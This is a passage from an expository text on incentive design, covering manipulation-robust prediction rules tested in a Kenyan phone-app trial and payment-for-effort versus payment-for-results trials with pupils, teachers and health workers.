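The cost of receiving a call includes effort that the app could not record, because a participant has to get someone else to call her, perhaps by asking a friend in person. Suppose that each request brings k calls on average and that making e requests costs ½c₀e². To get a more calls she needs a/k requests, so the cost parameter for receiving calls is c = c₀/k². The estimate of 1.11 for c could mean that requests always work (k = 1) and c₀ is 1.11, or that they work half the time (k = ½) and c₀ is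 0.28. The team can predict how people respond to a payment for calls from c alone, but it would also need k to predict how many requests they make.

### Payments for one behaviour that changed another

The app could record some of the hidden effort because it took place on the phone. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, each cent per call led to 0.7 more missed calls and 4.2 more texts sent. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that participants may have texted their contacts to ask them to call back. If so, this is a small real example of upstream effort, because people sent texts that earned nothing that week to bring in calls that the app paid for.

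However, the evidence for this is weak. With 64 behaviours, there are about 4,000 pairs in which paying for one behaviour might change another. If no payment affected any other behaviour, chance alone would produce about eight results as strong as the one for texts. Across all pairs, 3.6% of the effects were significantly positive and 1.8% were significantly negative, whereas chance would give about 2.5% of each. Some spillovers may therefore be real, but these figures don't show which ones.

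The team therefore set all spillovers to zero in its final model, treating each behaviour as if people changed it separately. In the hiring example, the same simplification would set C₁₂ to zero, so the model would show no effect of the filter on practice. The simplification mattered less in the field trial because the aim was to predict what the app would record, not to get people to do anything useful.

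### What happened when the app disclosed its rule

The team compared two ways of choosing a rule. The standard method, LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only a few features, assumes that people will not respond to the rule. The robust method uses the estimated costs to choose the weights that will be most accurate after people respond. For income, the standard rule paid about 301 shillings, plus 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, minus 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.11, dropped the reward for receiving one, and added a penalty of 0.12 for evening texts, which are harder to change.

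The model predicts a person's response by dividing the payment for a behavior by how hard that behavior is to change. It predicts that an average participant will send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule, but only about 3 fewer under the robust rule, in response to its general penalty on texts. If everyone responded equally, the team could correct for this by lowering the base payment. But some people change their phone use much more easily than others, so two people with the same income end up with different payments.

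In about a third of the challenges, participants learned only what the app was meant to guess. In the rest, they also got the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn. The table shows the typical error of the payments in dollars, averaged over all the targets. Payments could reach about $10.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

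Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's error and 11% higher than its own error when secret. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, had earlier reported a loss of about 8% under the robust rule. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

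These losses may be larger than usual because Björkegren and colleagues favoured targets for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. They note that this tends to select targets that are more sensitive to manipulation. The predictions were also weak even without gaming. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so the error was only about 1% smaller than if the app had paid everyone the same amount.

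Participants who did not see the rule were bad at guessing it. Across all challenges, 38.5% of the measured changes went in the direction that the secret rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the app disclosed the rule. In the income challenge, people who had to guess sent more texts on average, although the rule penalised texts. This increase was not statistically significant, but it would fit a mistaken belief that high earners text a lot.

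A lender that can't run months of experiments might instead ask people how hard each behaviour is to change. The team asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The difficulty implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. A rule based on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the predicted improvement in accuracy for income, but it made no difference for intelligence.

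The robust method is designed for cases where changing a behaviour does not change the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues say that their model does not cover a student who "games" a test by studying and learns something as a result. Using the method in such a case could do harm. If saving regularly is easy to start and makes borrowers more likely to repay, the method would treat saving as easily manipulated and might reduce its weight, which would weaken a useful incentive to save.

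### Pupils in three American cities

Pupils can at least partly change the causes of their results. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) describes trials in 203 schools with about 27,000 pupils, roughly half of whom were in schools that paid. The Dallas programme paid pupils for reading, while the New York and Chicago programmes paid for results.

In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester. They had to score at least 80% on a computer quiz about each book, so buying books that nobody reads, as families did in the admissions example, would not have earned them money. In New York, pupils earned money for their scores on ten tests a year, up to $25 a test in fourth grade and $50 in seventh. In Chicago, ninth graders earned $50 for each A, $35 for each B and $20 for each C in five subjects, every five weeks. They received half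 at once and were to get the rest when they graduated.

The table's last two columns show the effect, in standard deviations, on separate tests for which nobody got paid. A gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

| City and grade | Paid for | Average earned | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second | Books read | $14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| New York, fourth | Test scores | $139 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
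| New York, seventh | Test scores | $232 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Chicago, ninth | Course grades | $696 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

None of these effects is significantly different from zero. The trials were large enough to detect effects of 0.15 reliably, but they could have missed smaller gains, some of which would still have been worth the money.

Even the results that pupils were paid for hardly improved. In New York, seventh graders in schools that paid pupils scored 0.12 standard deviations lower in maths on the last paid test than unpaid pupils who took the same test. In Chicago, average grades rose by 0.09 standard deviations and pupils passed about half a course more, but both gains were marginally significant.

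The only clear gain was among Dallas pupils who took their reading test in English, whose scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Scores fell by 0.12 standard deviations among pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, but that fall was not significant. The pupils in bilingual classes had read about 15 books each, including 6 in English, and Fryer suggests that reading in English may have taken time from their academic Spanish. The programme paid for an input, the number of books read, but let pupils choose the language, so the payment still did not direct all of their effort.

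In a working paper with the same title, Fryer (2010) concluded that paying pupils for inputs, such as reading, raises achievement, and that paying them for outputs, such as test scores, does not. In the published article, he calls this interpretation speculative. No city randomly assigned some pupils to input pay and others to output pay, and the pupils in Dallas were younger than the others.

### Did pupils know how to raise their scores?

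Fryer's leading explanation for the difference is that pupils did not know what produces good results. A pupil in Dallas only had to know how to read a book, while one in New York had to work out how to get a better score. With quadratic costs and a payment of p per point,

effort on studying = p × (points she believes an hour of studying adds) / c

A pupil who believes that studying adds nothing will not study more, however high the payment per point, p, is. Seventh graders in New York earned twice as much per point as fourth graders but did no better, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

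The best evidence comes from interviews. Seven researchers followed twelve pupils in New York and their families, and also observed ten classrooms. The pupils were keen on the money. When one school asked pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously for a paid test every day. But when the researchers asked the pupils how they could earn more on the next test, every pupil found the question hard. They suggested reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help, although one girl said it would be nice to have a tutor.

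Twelve pupils are a small group, and a child may know that homework helps without thinking of it in an interview. But adults can also be wrong about what works. *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) cites research in which university students failed to recognise better study methods even after trying them, and experienced managers and farmers overlooked important inputs to their own work. These people had to discover the causes for themselves, unlike the participants in the college-application experiment, who saw every feature and its weight.

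Fryer discusses three other explanations. One is that pupils may know that studying helps but lack the self-control to do it now for a reward weeks later. Pupils in Dallas also had to wait for their money, because teachers added up the earnings only three times a year, but they learned right after each quiz whether they had earned $2.

Another possibility is that studying helps only when combined with something pupils can't control, such as a good teacher. In New York, fourth graders with better teachers gained 0.14 standard deviations from the maths payments, compared with 0.05 for the others. The pattern was reversed in seventh grade, so the evidence is inconclusive.

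Test scores may also depend too much on luck. The New York tests became harder as pupils answered correctly and sometimes covered material they had not been taught, and some pupils complained that the questions surprised them. Luck matters least when pupils are paid for reading books and most when they are paid for test scores, and the effects in the three cities were smaller where luck mattered more. But Fryer points out that a pupil who knows that studying raises her score on average still has a reason to study. If she does not know this, the problem is again a lack of knowledge.

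The size of the payments does not explain why Dallas did better. Fryer estimates that a pupil who improved by 0.25 standard deviations would have earned about $14 in Dallas and in New York's fourth grade, and more than $30 in the other two programmes.

Fryer could not observe how much pupils studied, so he surveyed them about things such as homework, lateness and asking for help. The payments had almost no effect on the combined answers, but the survey is a poor measure of hidden effort. Fewer than 40% of the questionnaires in Chicago came back. In New York, 58% came back from schools where pupils were paid but only 27% from the others, so the two groups of respondents may not be comparable. A pupil who replaced an hour of reading with an hour of test practice could also have given the same answers as before.

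Payment for results has worked elsewhere. In Kenya, a scholarship for girls with high test scores raised girls' scores by 0.19 standard deviations. Boys could not win it, but their scores rose by 0.08. In a small city in Ohio, payments for test results raised maths scores by 0.13 and did not significantly change scores in other subjects. Pupils, or their teachers and parents, can therefore sometimes find a way to improve the pupils' results.

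### Paying for practice or for the test in India

Hirshleifer compared the two kinds of payment within one trial in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, where pupils in grades four to six learned maths partly on tablets. In each unit of about six weeks, they worked through practice modules on topics such as multiplying two-digit numbers. Pupils finished a module once they had got eight of the last ten questions right at the first attempt. The software gave immediate feedback and showed a worked solution after a mistake.

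At the end of the unit, pupils took two tests a few days apart. Some classes earned points for progress on the modules, others earned points for correct answers on the first test, and a control group earned nothing. Pupils could spend their points on items such as erasers and chess sets. Nobody earned points for the second test, which Hirshleifer used to measure learning, so cheating or making a special effort on the first test just to earn points would not distort the comparison.

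| Paid for | Gain on the unpaid test | Cost of a 0.1 gain for one pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Practice modules | 0.58 | $0.32 |
| First test | 0.24 | $0.60 |

The gains are in standard deviations, relative to the control group. A gain of 0.58 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. The gain from paying for the test was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Paying for practice cost more per pupil, about $1.86 versus $1.44, but the larger gain made it nearly twice as cost-effective.

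The software also recorded how pupils worked on the modules when the modules earned them nothing. For pupils paid for test results, practice was an upstream feature with zero weight, like diet in the heart example. Informed patients with convex costs would have put effort into diet. But these pupils did not work noticeably harder on the modules than the control group, while pupils paid for the modules did. If the gain of 0.24 from paying for test results is real, it may have come from something the software did not record, such as listening to the teacher.

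Pupils' ignorance of how to raise their scores is a less obvious explanation here than in New York. Staff had told the classes that working through examples helps pupils learn, and the test drew its questions from the same pool as the modules, so the connection was hard to miss. Pupils might still not have known how much a little more concentration would add to their scores, which is harder to notice than the effect of practising at all. Class time for the modules was about the same for everyone, so pupils could respond mainly by working harder during it. Hirshleifer found that pupils paid for the modules got more done per minute.

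Impatience explains only part of the difference. Before the trial, Hirshleifer used choices with real rewards to identify which pupils were present-biased, meaning they gave extra weight to immediate rewards. Paying for modules helped present-biased pupils 0.28 standard deviations more than it helped the others. Pupils paid for modules saw their points rise as they worked, while pupils paid by the test had to wait until the end of the unit. But pupils without this bias also gained a lot from being paid for modules.

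The payments may also have differed in strength, even though a pupil could earn up to about 2,000 points, worth 200 rupees, in either group. Suppose one more unit of mastery on the modules raises the test result by s units, with a unit of either worth the same number of points. A pupil paid for the test then earns s times as much for the extra mastery as a pupil paid for modules. The incentives are equal only if s is 1. Hirshleifer had to assume this when setting the prices because nobody knew the true value.

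s is below 1 if pupils forget some of what they practised or would have answered some test questions correctly anyway. With quadratic costs and gains in proportion to effort, a value of about 0.4 would be enough to explain the whole difference between 0.24 and 0.58, even for patient pupils who knew exactly how much practice helps. A trial with several payment levels could test this. If higher payment for the test closed the gap, the original payment was probably too low, but if it made no difference, a lack of knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

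Hirshleifer acknowledges that mastering a module could count as an intermediate output rather than effort, since a pupil who already knows the material reaches mastery with less work. The software recorded answers and minutes but could not measure concentration. Its records still made it possible to reward a result much closer to effort than a test score is. This was safe because the modules made it hard to earn points without learning. For example, the software chose the questions at random, so a pupil could not easily copy a neighbour's answers. Paying for hours at the tablet would have been much easier to game, since a pupil could stay logged in while doing something else.

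### Teachers and health workers

Paying for one result can also draw effort away from others, as Holmstrom and Milgrom warned in their analysis of teachers' pay. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports a trial in 230 Pakistani schools that based some teachers' performance pay on their pupils' test scores and others' on their manager's evaluation. Both kinds of pay raised test scores by about the same amount, but pupils did worse on other outcomes when pay depended on test scores.

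A manager who visits a class can reward things that a formula based on test scores leaves out, such as preparing lessons well or encouraging shy pupils. This may be why evaluation by managers did less harm to other outcomes. But teachers can make a special effort just for the manager's visit.

Professionals may know more about what produces results than pupils do, and sometimes more than whoever pays them, which is an argument for paying them by results. Mohanan and colleagues (2021) tested this in India by paying some health workers for the care they gave and others for how their patients fared. According to Hirshleifer, the two kinds of payment were equally effective, but paying for the care given was much more cost-effective.

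Paying for a practice and paying for results can produce the same average gain even when individual workers' gains differ widely. Suppose two practices each improve patients' health by 1 point per unit of effort, and e units of effort on either one cost the worker ½e². A health authority knows about only one practice and pays 1 for each unit of it. Every health worker then does one unit, and health improves by 1 point per worker. If the authority instead pays 1 for each point of health, a worker who knows both practices does one unit of each and gains 2 points, while a worker who knows neither does nothing. If half the workers know both and half know neither, the average gain is 1 point under either payment.

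In this example, the authority does best to pay workers who know both practices by results and the others by inputs. It could use qualifications as a rough guide to who knows what, or let workers choose their own contract. A worker who knows both practices earns 2 under payment by results, which leaves a gain of 1 after subtracting 1 for her effort. She would gain only 0.5 under payment for inputs, so she would choose payment by results. A worker who knows neither practice would choose payment for inputs, because that contract specifies which practice to follow.

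Both kinds of payment cost the authority the same on average in this example, but in practice patients' health also depends on things no health worker controls. If the authority pays for every recovery, it also pays for any that would have happened without extra effort. Paying only for improvement over the expected outcome avoids this, but the authority then has to predict each patient's outcome, and a health worker can gain by choosing patients who are healthier than their records indicate.
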